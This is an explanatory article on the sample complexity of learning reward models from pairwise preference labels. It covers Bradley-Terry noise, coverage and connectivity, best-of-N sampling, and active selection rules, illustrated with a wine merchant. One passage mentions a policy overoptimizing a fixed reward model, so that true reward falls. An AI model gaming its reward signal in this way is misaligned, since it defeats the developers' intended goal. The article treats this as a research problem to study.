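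| Reward gap | Chance of the likelier label | Information in one label | Labels worth one label at a tie | 1/γ² if this is the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 | 91 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 | 3,205 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 101 | 164,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,507 | 485 million |

This is consistent with the earlier result that near ties take the most labels to settle, because measuring the gap between two options is a different task from finding out which is better. If the gap is 0.1, a hundred labels measure it with a standard error of 0.2, which is accurate but leaves the better option in doubt. If the gap is 4, the standard error is larger, at 0.75, but the order is clear.

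The last column shows how the reward range enters the bound. Zhu and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than *L*, so every reward lies between −*LB* and *LB*, and the largest possible gap is 2*LB*. They set γ to the information in a label at that gap:

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}$$

(The lemma is printed with *LB* in the exponents, but its proof uses 2*LB*.) The number of labels needed for a given error grows as 1/γ², so when the maximum gap is already large, each unit added to it multiplies that number by about *e*², or 7.4. With a maximum gap of 10, the bound is too large to be useful for planning.

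Much of this factor arises because the proof treats every label as if it came from the most one-sided pair possible, while a typical dataset also contains many close pairs. The *d*/(2*n*) rule doesn't include γ, because log loss gives little weight to errors in score gaps when those errors barely change the predicted label. But some dependence on the range is unavoidable if the goal is accurate scores. Shah and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the scores, the worst-case error is infinite for any estimator. No practical number of labels can distinguish a gap of 20 from a gap of 30.

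Earlier algorithms that gather labels during training had the same exponential factor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduces SE-POPO, which it presents as the first with a guarantee free of the exponential dependence, refuting a 2024 conjecture that the dependence was inevitable. The choice of opponent matters because two good responses are hard to tell apart when annotators compare each of them only with a poor one. If the good responses beat the poor one by reward gaps of 6 and 7, their win rates are 99.75% and 99.91%, and measuring the difference between the two responses this way takes almost 600 times as many labels as comparing them directly. SE-POPO depends on exploration, so its guarantee does not improve the bound for comparisons drawn at random from a fixed pool.

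### Directions that the comparisons miss

The error in the bound is an average over the labelled comparisons, and a small average can hide a large error elsewhere. For a new comparison with feature difference *v*, the error in the reward gap is at most

$$\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\times\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}$$

The first factor measures coverage. It is small if the options in many labelled comparisons differed in the same way as those in the new one, and large if few did. A merchant who only has the customer compare reds with other reds learns nothing about the weight the customer gives to colour. If one tasting in a hundred compares a red with a white, he learns that weight about as well as he would with a hundredth of the labels.

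Zhu and colleagues show how badly this can go with an example of four options, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Annotators compare the first two *n* − 1 times, and the second with the third only once. The third is better than the second by one point, but there is a 27% chance that the single label favours the second. If it does, the fitted model generally ranks the first or second option highest, and choosing that option loses at least one point of reward relative to the best one. The expected loss from choosing the model's top-ranked option stays above 0.1 however large *n* is, because more labels on the first pair cannot correct the one label on the other.

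To fix this, they subtract a penalty from each option's score, which is larger the more poorly the data covers that option, and pick the option with the highest remaining score. In the example, the loss then shrinks as 1/√*n*, because the data does cover the one feature that separates the best option from the third. In general, the guaranteed loss is on the order of Λ√(*d*/*n*), where Λ is the coverage factor for the best responses. They also proved that no method can improve on this order. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed for the same guarantee.

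When each item has its own score, coverage depends on the network that the comparisons form. Suppose forty wines are so close in quality that every label carries about 0.25 of information. If the merchant compares them only in a chain, the first with the second, then the second with the third, errors accumulate along it. To get equally accurate scores on average, he needs (40 + 1)/3, or about 14, times as many tastings as he would with pairs drawn at random from all 780. Shah and colleagues tested five such networks with 140 paid online workers per task, who judged the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. Estimates were most accurate when all pairs were compared and least accurate with the chain. Random selection from the whole pool is therefore a reasonable design, though these results don't show how much a better choice of comparisons could save.

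### How the source of the pairs changes the count

Λ applies to weighted sums. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends the idea to any family of reward functions with a quantity called connectivity. Any two functions in the family have a ratio, which is how much their reward gaps disagree on the training comparisons divided by how much they disagree on the options where the project will use the model. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs. If it is close to zero, the family contains two functions that are hard to tell apart using the labels but score those options very differently. For a weighted sum, connectivity equals the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix.

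Their second quantity is the margin, the size of the true reward gap in a test pair. The model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the margin. Combining the two gives a lower limit on accuracy, for any threshold *k*:

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;P(\text{margin}\ge k)-\frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}$$

Here λ_conn is the connectivity, *D* is a constant, and Comp measures how flexible the family is relative to the number of labels. This bound is more general, but it shrinks more slowly than *d*/*n* because Comp falls only as 1/√*n*.

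Pukdee and colleagues then trained four reward models on 10,000 pairs each. All four were weighted sums of features from the same frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and differed only in the source of their pairs. The researchers tested them on general instructions from UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model.

| Training pairs | Main content | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
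|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness and safety | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | Answers on Reddit | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of labels, accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%. The two safety datasets have good margins but poor connectivity to general instructions, and both led to lower accuracy than SHP, which has poor margins but good connectivity. Connectivity tracks accuracy only loosely, though. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. The results from these four datasets also don't rule out the simpler explanation that a model does best on the kind of prompt it trained on.

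Best-of-*N* sampling, a common way of making pairs, changes both margins and connectivity. A language model writes *N* responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the program pairs it with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that margins grow in proportion to *N* in a simplified version where the rejected response is a fresh random draw. Connectivity can fall exponentially, because nearly every pair then contains a top response and the data gives little information about how middling responses compare with one another.

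The margins are wider partly because of the sampling. In the simplified version, the fitted reward gap between a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the median is about (*N* − 1) ln(0.9/0.5). With *N* = 2 the gap is 0.59, which predicts that people prefer the better response 64% of the time. With *N* = 16 it is 8.8, which predicts 99.98%, regardless of how often people would actually choose that response. The responses keep their order, but the scores no longer predict how often people prefer one to another. Since accuracy depends only on order, the stretched scores can still help when labels are few.

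On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2. The judge was a reward model that scored every response without noise, so this fourfold reduction in pairs doesn't show a fourfold saving in human effort. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best of *N* takes log₂ *N* comparisons, or 4 for sixteen responses. But that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, and the number of matches is *N* − 1, or 15. An annotator who worked by comparisons would therefore make 30,720 of them for the 2,048 pairs, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with *N* = 2. Best-of-16 saves human effort only where people can quickly spot the best of many options, as they perhaps can with images.

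The advantage of a large *N* also fades with more data. In tests on synthetic data, *N* = 2 caught up with the larger values by 8,192 pairs, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than *N* = 8. On UltraFeedback, the larger values never fell behind. Accuracy also depended on the quality of the responses in the pool. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses before sampling raised it, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. The theory predicts this, because the margin between two responses widens when more of the pool lies between them in quality.

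### What changes with a neural reward model

Most reward models for language are neural networks whose features also change during training, so a planner can no longer look up *d*. Using the number of parameters instead gives absurdly high estimates. Under the *d*/(2*n*) rule, a network with eight billion parameters would need 400 billion labels to reach an excess loss of 0.01. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a counterexample in which researchers trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among 80 images. On test data, it reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that it scored a random positive case above a random negative one 92% of the time.

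A better candidate for *d* is hidden in the proof of the original bound. Before Zhu and colleagues round it up to *d*, the sum over directions is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}$$

where μᵢ is the amount by which the compared options vary along direction *i*. This is the effective dimension. A direction with variation far above λ counts as nearly one, and a direction with far less counts as nearly zero. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has 4,096 features whose variation falls off as 1/*i*², and that λ is 0.0001. The effective dimension is then about 154, and the rule gives 7,700 labels at a target of 0.01 instead of 204,800. The penalty λ adds an error of its own, which is small if the reward hardly depends on the neglected directions.

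Pretraining helps because it can supply features of this kind. A language model trained on a lot of text already represents much of what distinguishes a polite answer from a rude one, so the labels are needed only to determine which distinctions people care about. Zhu and colleagues likewise expect the features of meaningful text to occupy few dimensions. Pukdee and colleagues' four reward models are consistent with this. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so 10,000 pairs give 2.4 labels per feature. At that ratio the simple rule predicts an excess loss of 0.2, close to a third of the loss from pure guessing, yet the best model reached 82% accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rule is unreliable with so few labels per feature, and a model can be accurate even when its probabilities are poor. A planner can't calculate the effective dimension in advance without knowing λ and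 which directions matter for the reward, and full fine-tuning changes the directions. Zhu and colleagues' bound for curved reward functions contains a term that does not shrink as labels are added, and they leave its removal as an open problem.

Collecting more labels also can't correct a wrong model of preference. If people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, maximum likelihood converges to the scores that fit those choices best under the formula. In the paper on connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues simulated data that followed the formula and data that broke it. Increasing the number of labels from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted preference from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on data that followed the formula, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points on data that broke it. Even on data that followed the formula, the error fell only 2.5-fold, whereas the √(*d*/*n*)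 rate would give a 32-fold fall for 1,024 times as many labels. They suspect that choices violate the formula particularly when someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

The number of labels needed is hardest to calculate when the reward is used to train a policy, such as a language model that writes the responses. All the label counts above assume that future comparisons resemble past ones, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that few labelled pairs resemble. Zhu and colleagues connect their four-option example to a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which the true reward first rose and then fell as a language model trained against a fixed reward model. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from the original model, which keeps it near responses that the labels cover. The further they let it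 move, the larger Λ becomes, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of Λ.

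## Calculating the most that choosing comparisons could save

Choosing comparisons well saves the most when labels contain no errors. Suppose a customer has an ideal sweetness somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1 and always prefers whichever wine is closer to it. Her choice between two wines then shows whether her ideal lies below or above their midpoint. If the merchant offers her wines at 0.4 and 0.6, for example, choosing the one at 0.4 means her ideal is below 0.5.

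Binary search always tests the midpoint that halves the remaining range. After nine labels the range is 1/512 of the scale, so a guess in its middle is within 0.001 of her ideal. If the merchant draws midpoints at random, more and more of them fall outside the remaining range, where he already knows the answer. After *n* random labels the range is about 2/(*n* + 1) wide on average, so he needs about 1,000 labels for the same accuracy. An error of ε takes about 1/ε random labels but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones, so halving the error doubles the number of random labels needed but adds only one chosen label.

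*Activized Learning* (2011) combines binary search with any method that normally learns from random labels. The program sorts *m* unlabelled cases, uses log₂ *m* + 1 questions to find the point where the label changes, and fills in the other labels itself. With 1,024 cases, a person labels only 11.

For some problems, choosing which labels to collect saves little, even when every label is correct. Suppose the merchant is looking for faulty bottles that all come from one short run of bottle numbers. Until he opens a faulty one, every label is the same and gives no hint of where to look. Finding a run that covers 1% of the cellar can take around 100 labels however he chooses them. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) credits Sanjoy Dasgupta with showing in 2005 that most problems of interest are like this. In the worst case, active selection needs essentially as many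 labels as random selection, although assumptions about the data can restore the saving. The same difficulty arises in reward learning when few responses contain a serious fault.

### Ranking items with known features

In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied the same kind of search with more than one feature. Each of *n* items has a known position in a space of *d* dimensions, such as sweetness and acidity when *d* is 2. The customer's ideal is an unknown point in that space, and she ranks the items by their distance from it. The model also covers rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

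Counting the possible rankings gives a minimum number of labels that any method needs. Each label has two possible values, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the remaining rankings possible. Identifying one of *M* rankings therefore takes at least log₂ *M* labels in the worst case. Forty wines have 40! possible orders, about 8 × 10⁴⁷, so the minimum is 160 labels. If sweetness and acidity determine the ranking, only 294,711 orders are possible and the minimum is 19.

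For any two wines, the points equally far from both form a straight line, and a label shows which side of that line the customer's ideal is on. The 780 lines cut the plane into 294,711 regions, each corresponding to one ranking, so only that many orders are possible. For large *n*, the count in *d* dimensions is roughly *n*²ᵈ/(2ᵈ*d*!), so the minimum number of labels grows in proportion to *d* log *n*, compared with *n* log *n* for arbitrary orders.

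Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to this minimum. It adds the items one at a time in random order. It asks for a comparison only if two ideal points that both fit all the earlier labels would give different answers. Otherwise, it infers the label. Once *k* items are in place, the chance that it has to ask for the comparison between a new item and any one of them is on the order of *d*/*k*². The new item has *k* such comparisons, so it needs about *d*/*k* labels. Summing over all the items gives a total on the order of *d* log *n*. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum.

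Random selection needs far more comparisons, because the pairs drawn must include every pair whose line borders the customer's region. Each region has at least *d* borders, so the chance that *m* random pairs out of *N* determine the ranking is at most about (*m*/*N*)ᵈ. With forty wines and two features, a 50% chance of success requires at least 552 of the 780 possible tastings.

Much of this gap comes from requiring an exact order. Jamieson and Nowak also proved that any ranking that orders *m* randomly chosen items correctly puts only about *d*/*m*² of all pairs the wrong way round. A merchant could therefore have the customer compare every pair among *m* randomly chosen wines, which takes about *m*²/2 labels. Keeping the share of wrongly ordered pairs to ε would take on the order of *d*/ε labels, regardless of how many wines he stocks. Active selection still needs fewer labels, but the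 difference is again between 1/ε and log(1/ε) rather than between nearly all pairs and a handful.

The *d* log *n* result is an average that treats every possible ranking as equally likely. Even with two features, an unlucky arrangement of items can force any method to ask for *n* − 1 labels. The saving also depends on having few features relative to the number of items. When *n* is no more than *d* + 1, all *n*! orders are possible, so knowing the items' positions rules none of them out. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so this applies to any set of up to 4,097 responses.

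### Labels with a fixed error rate

Suppose now that each label is wrong with probability *q*, however different the two options are. With majority voting, the number of repeats of each comparison grows as 1/(1 − 2*q*)². This factor is 6.25 when 30% of labels are wrong, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Jamieson and Nowak's total then becomes proportional to

$$\frac{d\,\log^2(n/\delta)}{(1-2q)^2}$$

where δ is the permitted risk of error. The second logarithm comes from the extra repeats that a longer search needs, as in noisy sorting.

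*Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) gives a lower limit with the same two parts as Gu and Xu's formula for sorting, one for finding the answer and one for confirming it. Singling out one of *M* possibilities takes, on average, at least about

$$\frac{\log_2 M}{I(q)}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

labels, where *I*(*q*) is again the information in one noisy label. If sweetness alone determines the order of forty wines, 781 orders are possible. Correct labels could settle the order in 10 comparisons. When 30% are wrong, each label carries only 0.119 bits and the formula gives about 90 for a 5% risk of error.

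A fixed error rate increases the number of labels needed by a similar factor whether comparisons are chosen carefully or at random, so the ratio between the two methods stays largely the same.

If one person answers all the questions, repeating a question may only repeat the mistake. To check whether A ranks above B, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm instead compares each of them with the items between them and counts the answers as votes. If A does rank above B, then A ranks above all of these items, and they all rank above B. Close neighbours have few items between them, so the algorithm skips items it cannot place.

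They tested this version on people's judgments of how similar 100 audio recordings were, with the recordings placed on a two-dimensional map. The algorithm used 14.5% of the possible comparisons, and its results differed from 31% of the human labels, compared with 23% for the map itself. Because the algorithm's results were worse and they did not test the same number of comparisons chosen at random, this is not a label saving in the usual sense. They had also built the map from the similarity judgments, which a new project would not yet have.

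### Why near ties remove the exponential saving

Under the Bradley-Terry model, binary search homes in on near ties, where the customer's labels are least reliable. For a small reward gap ε, she picks the better wine with probability of about ½ + ε/4. The error rate *q* is then ½ − ε/4, so 1 − 2*q* is ε/2 and the repetition factor is

$$\frac{1}{(1-2q)^2}=\frac{4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This comes to 400 at a gap of 0.1 and 40,000 at a gap of 0.01. Nearly all the labels go to the last steps of the search. If each step has twice the gap of the next, it needs a quarter as many labels, so all the earlier steps together add only about a third to the number used in the final step. The total therefore hardly depends on the logarithmic number of steps, which is what let binary search use so few labels.

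*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists results for both kinds of noise on a single scale. For a fixed set of features, the number of actively chosen labels grows as (1/ε)^(2κ−2), where ε is the share of cases that the learner gets wrong and κ describes how noisy the hardest cases are. If the labels' error rate stays below some limit under 50%, κ is 1 and the exponent is 0, so the number of labels grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

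Bradley-Terry noise corresponds to κ = 2 when the pool contains pairs with every size of gap. Suppose a model misorders only the closest pairs, which make up a share ε of the pool. Their gaps are at most proportional to ε, so people reject the model's choice only slightly more often than they would reject the right one. The difference is proportional to ε on each of these pairs and to ε² over the whole pool. The exponent 2 is κ, and it gives a label count of order 1/ε². If the pool had no near ties, with a smallest gap of 0.85 for example, at most 30% of labels on any pair would be wrong, and the label count would be logarithmic again.

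The number of labels random selection needs here depends on whether the learner uses the Bradley-Terry curve. Without the curve, only labels on close pairs help place the boundary between them. About one in every 1/ε random draws is such a pair, so collecting 1/ε² useful labels takes about 1/ε³ labels in all. Hanneke and Yang proved that, over nearly the whole range of this type of noise, active selection always needs fewer labels than random selection once the target is strict enough.

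Random selection is a stronger baseline when a project fits a Bradley-Terry reward model. The model's curve connects all the comparisons, so a label on an unequal pair also helps to locate the ties. Random selection then needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, in line with the √(*d*/*n*) rate for the error. The number of labels that active selection needs grows at the same rate, so it can save only a constant factor.

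A learner can regain the exponential saving if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. Yinglun Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that achieves this without any limit on the noise, by declining to make uncertain predictions at a controlled penalty. A merchant can leave two similar wines unranked, but a reward model used for training has to score every response.

### Concentrating labels on the hard pairs

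A constant factor can still be large. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, calculate how it depends on the particular problem. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the pool of pairs is fixed. The goal is to predict the better option in every pair, with at most a risk δ of getting any of them wrong. Apart from logarithms, the main term in their label count is

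$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{\|z\|^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{(z\cdot\theta^*)^2},\qquad H(\lambda)=\sum_z \lambda_z\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^{\top}$$

- *z* is the difference between the features of the two options in a pair.
- θ* is the true list of weights, so *z*·θ* is the pair's reward gap.
- λ is a plan that gives each pair a share of the labels.
- *p*_z is the chance that an annotator prefers the first option in the pair.
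- *H*(λ) is the average information in a label under that plan.

Dividing the top of the fraction by *n* gives the variance of the estimated gap after *n* labels. A pair's order is clear once the confidence interval for its gap excludes zero, and the fraction measures how many labels that takes. The maximum gives the hardest pair under a given plan, and the minimum gives the plan that makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. This plan depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds and drops pairs from its list of targets as their order becomes clear.

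Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons any reliable algorithm needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ρ* is within a factor of about 7 of this bound when the largest gap in the pool is 4. At a gap of 10, the factor is about 2,750, because labels on very unequal pairs carry little information.

Their example has *d* pairs, each of which differs in its own feature, so a label on one pair gives no information about the others. The reward gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is ε. Settling a pair takes about 1/gap² labels. An algorithm that divides its labels evenly must give every pair as many as the hardest pair needs, or about *d*/ε² in total. An algorithm that stops requesting labels for a pair once it is settled needs only about *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the first needs about 10,000 labels and the second about 200, ignoring constants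 and logarithms.

The even division in their proof comes from an existing selection rule, which always picks the pair with the widest confidence interval. Random draws from the same hundred pairs would also spread the labels roughly evenly, so the ratio gives a fair idea of the saving over random selection. It falls quickly as more pairs become hard:

| Pairs with a gap of 0.1 (the rest have a gap of 1) | Labels, divided evenly | Labels, focused on unsettled pairs | Saving |
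|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 199 | 50 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,090 | 9 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 5,050 | 2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

When every pair is equally hard, all of them stay unsettled until the end, so labeling one pair is no more useful than labeling another. This is true whether the pairs are all easy or all near ties.

Real pools usually contain gaps of many sizes. Suppose the hundred gaps are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. An even division takes a million labels and a focused one takes about 16,350, a 61-fold saving. But 10,000 of the focused labels go to the closest pair. If the merchant ignores any gap below 0.1 and gives up on a pair after 100 labels, the totals fall to 10,000 and about 1,850, and the saving falls to 5.4-fold.

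The saving from active selection almost disappears in this example if the scores must be accurate as well as in the right order. Measuring each gap to within 0.1 takes hundreds of labels, whether the pair is easy or hard.

The full label count in Zhao and Jun's theorem is also far too large for planning. It includes a warm-up stage in which the number of labels grows roughly as *d*². In the 100-pair example with a 5% risk of error, the formula for that stage alone gives more than 200 million labels. Their confidence intervals also require comparisons chosen without reference to the labels, so the algorithm ends by repeating all the comparisons from its main rounds and fitting the reward model to the new answers. They propose a simpler greedy rule that avoids both the warm-up and the repetition, and their analysis of that rule gives the figure of *d* + 1/ε².

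### Guarantees for the worst case

A guarantee that holds for every problem must hold even when all pairs are equally hard, so it cannot show much benefit from adapting the comparisons to the labels. According to Zhao and Jun, earlier theorems by Das and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues, and Scheid and colleagues are of this kind. The theorems measure error differently, but their bounds typically shrink as *d*/√*T* after *T* labels, whatever the reward gaps.

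For comparisons drawn from a fixed source, the guarantee by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao is of order Λ√(*d*/*n*), where Λ measures how poorly the data covers the responses that matter. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the labels can always be divided among the comparisons in the pool so that Λ² is at most *d* for every comparison. Substituting Λ = √*d* gives *d*/√*n*, the same rate as the active guarantees. Choosing comparisons for coverage can therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of up to Λ²/*d*, where Λ is the value for the fixed source. If random draws already cover the pool well, Λ² is close to *d* and choosing saves almost no labels.

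The gain can be large in an unbalanced pool. When only one random tasting in a hundred compares a red with a white, Λ² for colour is 100. If the merchant needs just one other weight, splitting the comparisons evenly between the two weights lowers Λ² for colour to 2, so he learns the weight for colour with a fiftieth of the labels. He can see the colour of every wine before the customer tastes any, so he can balance the comparisons in advance and get this saving without a rule that learns from labels.

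Other algorithms receive comparisons one at a time. They estimate the reward gap for each comparison and request a label only if the gap's confidence interval includes zero. Ayush Sekhari and colleagues in 2023, and Kaixuan Ji, Jiafan He and Quanquan Gu in 2024, proved that such rules need on the order of *d*²/Δ² labels, where Δ is the smallest margin by which the best option beats another.

The bound follows from a limit on how often the algorithm's confidence interval can be wide. The interval's half-width is about √*d* times a length ‖*x*‖, which shrinks as similar comparisons receive labels. The algorithm collects a label only when the half-width is larger than about Δ, so each labelled comparison has ‖*x*‖² above about Δ²/*d*. The sum of ‖*x*‖² over all labelled comparisons is at most about *d*, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The number of labelled comparisons is therefore at most about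 *d* divided by Δ²/*d*, which is *d*²/Δ².

With 10 features (*d*) and a margin (Δ) of 0.5, the skipping bound of *d*²/Δ² is 400 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, whether a thousand or a million comparisons arrive. That may be a large saving over labeling everything, but random selection can also stop early. If its draws cover the pool as well as possible, its worst-case error after *n* labels is *d*/√*n*, which falls to Δ after the same *d*²/Δ² labels. The skipping bound therefore does not prove a saving over random selection with good coverage.

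### How disagreement reduces the saving

For most projects, average accuracy over many comparisons matters more than ordering every pair correctly. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, calculated how much active selection saves under that measure. They studied logistic regression, which predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of features, with a rule that always requests a label for the case where the current model's prediction is closest to 50:50. Their theory uses a two-stage version of the rule, which first fits a rough model to labels for randomly chosen cases, then requests labels mostly for cases near that model's boundary.

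The calculation compares the Fisher information, *p*(1 − *p*), in random labels and in labels at the boundary, where *p* is the probability of one of the two answers. If the features that determine *p* are independent of the others, the average information in a random label is proportional to the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Labels at the boundary carry the maximum, ¼. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the information in each, so with many labels

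$$\text{label saving}\approx\frac{1/4}{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}$$

The irreducible error, written Err, is the share of labels that even the best possible model would get wrong. If the model's probabilities are right on average, the denominator lies between Err/2 and Err, so the saving is between 1/(4 Err) and 1/(2 Err). The saving is between 25 and 50 when the irreducible error is 1%, between 2.5 and 5 when it is 10%, and at most 1.7 when it is 30%. The saving is larger when answers are nearly certain because random selection then wastes most of its labels, whereas almost every comparison is worth asking about when labels are very noisy.

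Mussmann and Liang checked this on 21 real datasets with at least 10,000 cases each, from fields such as medicine, ecology and physics. Both methods started with 100 random labels and could use up to 1,000. The saving correlated at 0.79 with the inverse of the error, and was at least 3 whenever the error was below 10%. They excluded two datasets on which active selection beat a model trained on all the data, and two others on which the comparison made little sense.

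Their simulations, which drew cases from two overlapping clouds of points, suggest that the formula is optimistic for small budgets. When the best possible model would get 21% of the labels wrong, the saving stayed below 1.1, though the formula gives at least 1.2. When the clouds were further apart and the best possible model would get about 1% wrong, the saving was around 5 after 1,000 random labels and still rising. The formula describes the limit for very many labels, which a project may never reach.

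They also cite an experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv with neural networks that classified images. The saving was a factor of 6 on handwritten digits, where the error was 1%, and a factor of 2 on a dataset with 10% error. Active selection saved nothing on a third dataset, which had 35% error.

The calculation applies directly to preferences in one respect. A Bradley-Terry reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression on feature differences, and the "boundary" is a tie between two responses. The saving can also be written in terms of something that a project can measure. Two annotators who independently label the same comparison agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *a* is their average rate of agreement, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is (1 − *a*)/2, and the formula becomes

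$$\text{label saving}\approx\frac{1}{2(1-a)}$$

| Agreement between two annotators | Expected label saving |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.7 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 95% | 10 |

Annotators typically agree on 60% to 80% of comparisons between language-model responses, which would put the saving at a factor of 1.25 to 2.5. This is much less than the fiftyfold saving in Zhao and Jun's example because the goals differ. Most of the labels in their example went to settling one pair in a hundred, on which annotators were split 52.5 to 47.5. Getting that pair wrong would lower average accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

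Some of the formula's assumptions are doubtful for text, including that tied pairs differ as much in their features as other pairs do. Two wines can tie because one is better in sweetness and the other in acidity, and labels on such pairs show how the customer trades one against the other. But two responses often tie because they are nearly identical, and labels on those pairs provide very little information. If the feature differences in tied pairs were half as large as in random ones, each label would carry a quarter as much information about the weights. An expected saving factor of 2 would become 0.5, so active selection would need twice as many labels as random selection. Choosing ties between very different responses would increase the saving.

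Mussmann and Liang also count only whether the predicted label is right. Ties show how much acidity a customer would accept for more sweetness, but not whether she picks the better of two unequal wines 60% or 95% of the time. A reward model trained only on ties could therefore order responses well but give its scores the wrong scale. This error doesn't affect Mussmann and Liang's measure, because the scale doesn't change which label a model predicts. A developer who needs calibrated preference probabilities has to label some unequal pairs as well, which leaves fewer labels for ties.

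The formula also assumes that the reward model will face the same mix of comparisons as the pool contains. If training moves a language model towards kinds of responses that are rare in the pool, choosing pairs that cover those responses can save more than the agreement rate suggests.

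## Choosing a rule for selecting comparisons

An active selection rule scores every comparison in the pool and sends the highest-scoring ones to annotators. Most rules compute the score from *g*, the current reward model's estimate of the size of the reward gap between the two options, and *h*, the half-width of the confidence interval around that estimate. The true gap probably lies between *g* − *h* and *g* + *h*. Suppose a pool contains four pairs, each with the apparently better option first.

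| Pair | Estimated gap *g* | Half-width *h* | Plausible gaps | Chance that the annotator prefers the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 55% to 99% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 35% to 73% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 45% to 60% |
| D | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 82% to 99% |

Each of the four pairs is the best choice under at least one common rule.

| Rule | Picks the pair with | Pick | Goal it serves |
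|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest estimated gap | the lowest *g* | C | Few wrong predictions, once the model is roughly right |
| Widest interval | the highest *h* | A | Accurate scores across the whole pool |
| Information gain | the widest range of preference chances | A | Accurate preference probabilities |
| Remaining uncertainty | the highest *h* − *g* | B | The right order in every pair |
| Largest plausible gap | the highest *g* + *h* | D | Clear training pairs for DPO |

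### Near ties and wide intervals

Mussmann and Liang analysed the smallest-gap rule, also called uncertainty sampling. It selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap because a label carries the most information at a tie. However, the rule ignores *h*. C's gap is already known to within 0.3, so another label on C would change little, while B has almost the same estimated gap and is much less certain. The rule also depends on the estimates being roughly right. If a pair's gap is wrongly estimated at 3, the rule won't select that pair for the label that could correct the estimate.

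The widest-interval rule comes from the statistics of experimental design. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the half-width for a pair with feature difference *x* is

$$h(x)=c\,\sqrt{x^{\top}H^{-1}x},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,x_ix_i^{\top},\qquad w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$$

The sum runs over the comparisons labelled so far, *p*ᵢ is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first option, *c* sets the confidence level, and λ is a small penalty on large weights. Each labelled comparison makes *H* larger in the direction of its *x*, which narrows the intervals for similar pairs.

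Two classic criteria use this matrix. G-optimal design divides the labels among comparisons to make the widest interval in the pool as narrow as possible. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for the weights by maximising the determinant of *H*. Labelling one more comparison multiplies that determinant by 1 + *w* *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*, so a D-optimal rule that picks one comparison at a time also favours comparisons with wide intervals, with some preference for near ties.

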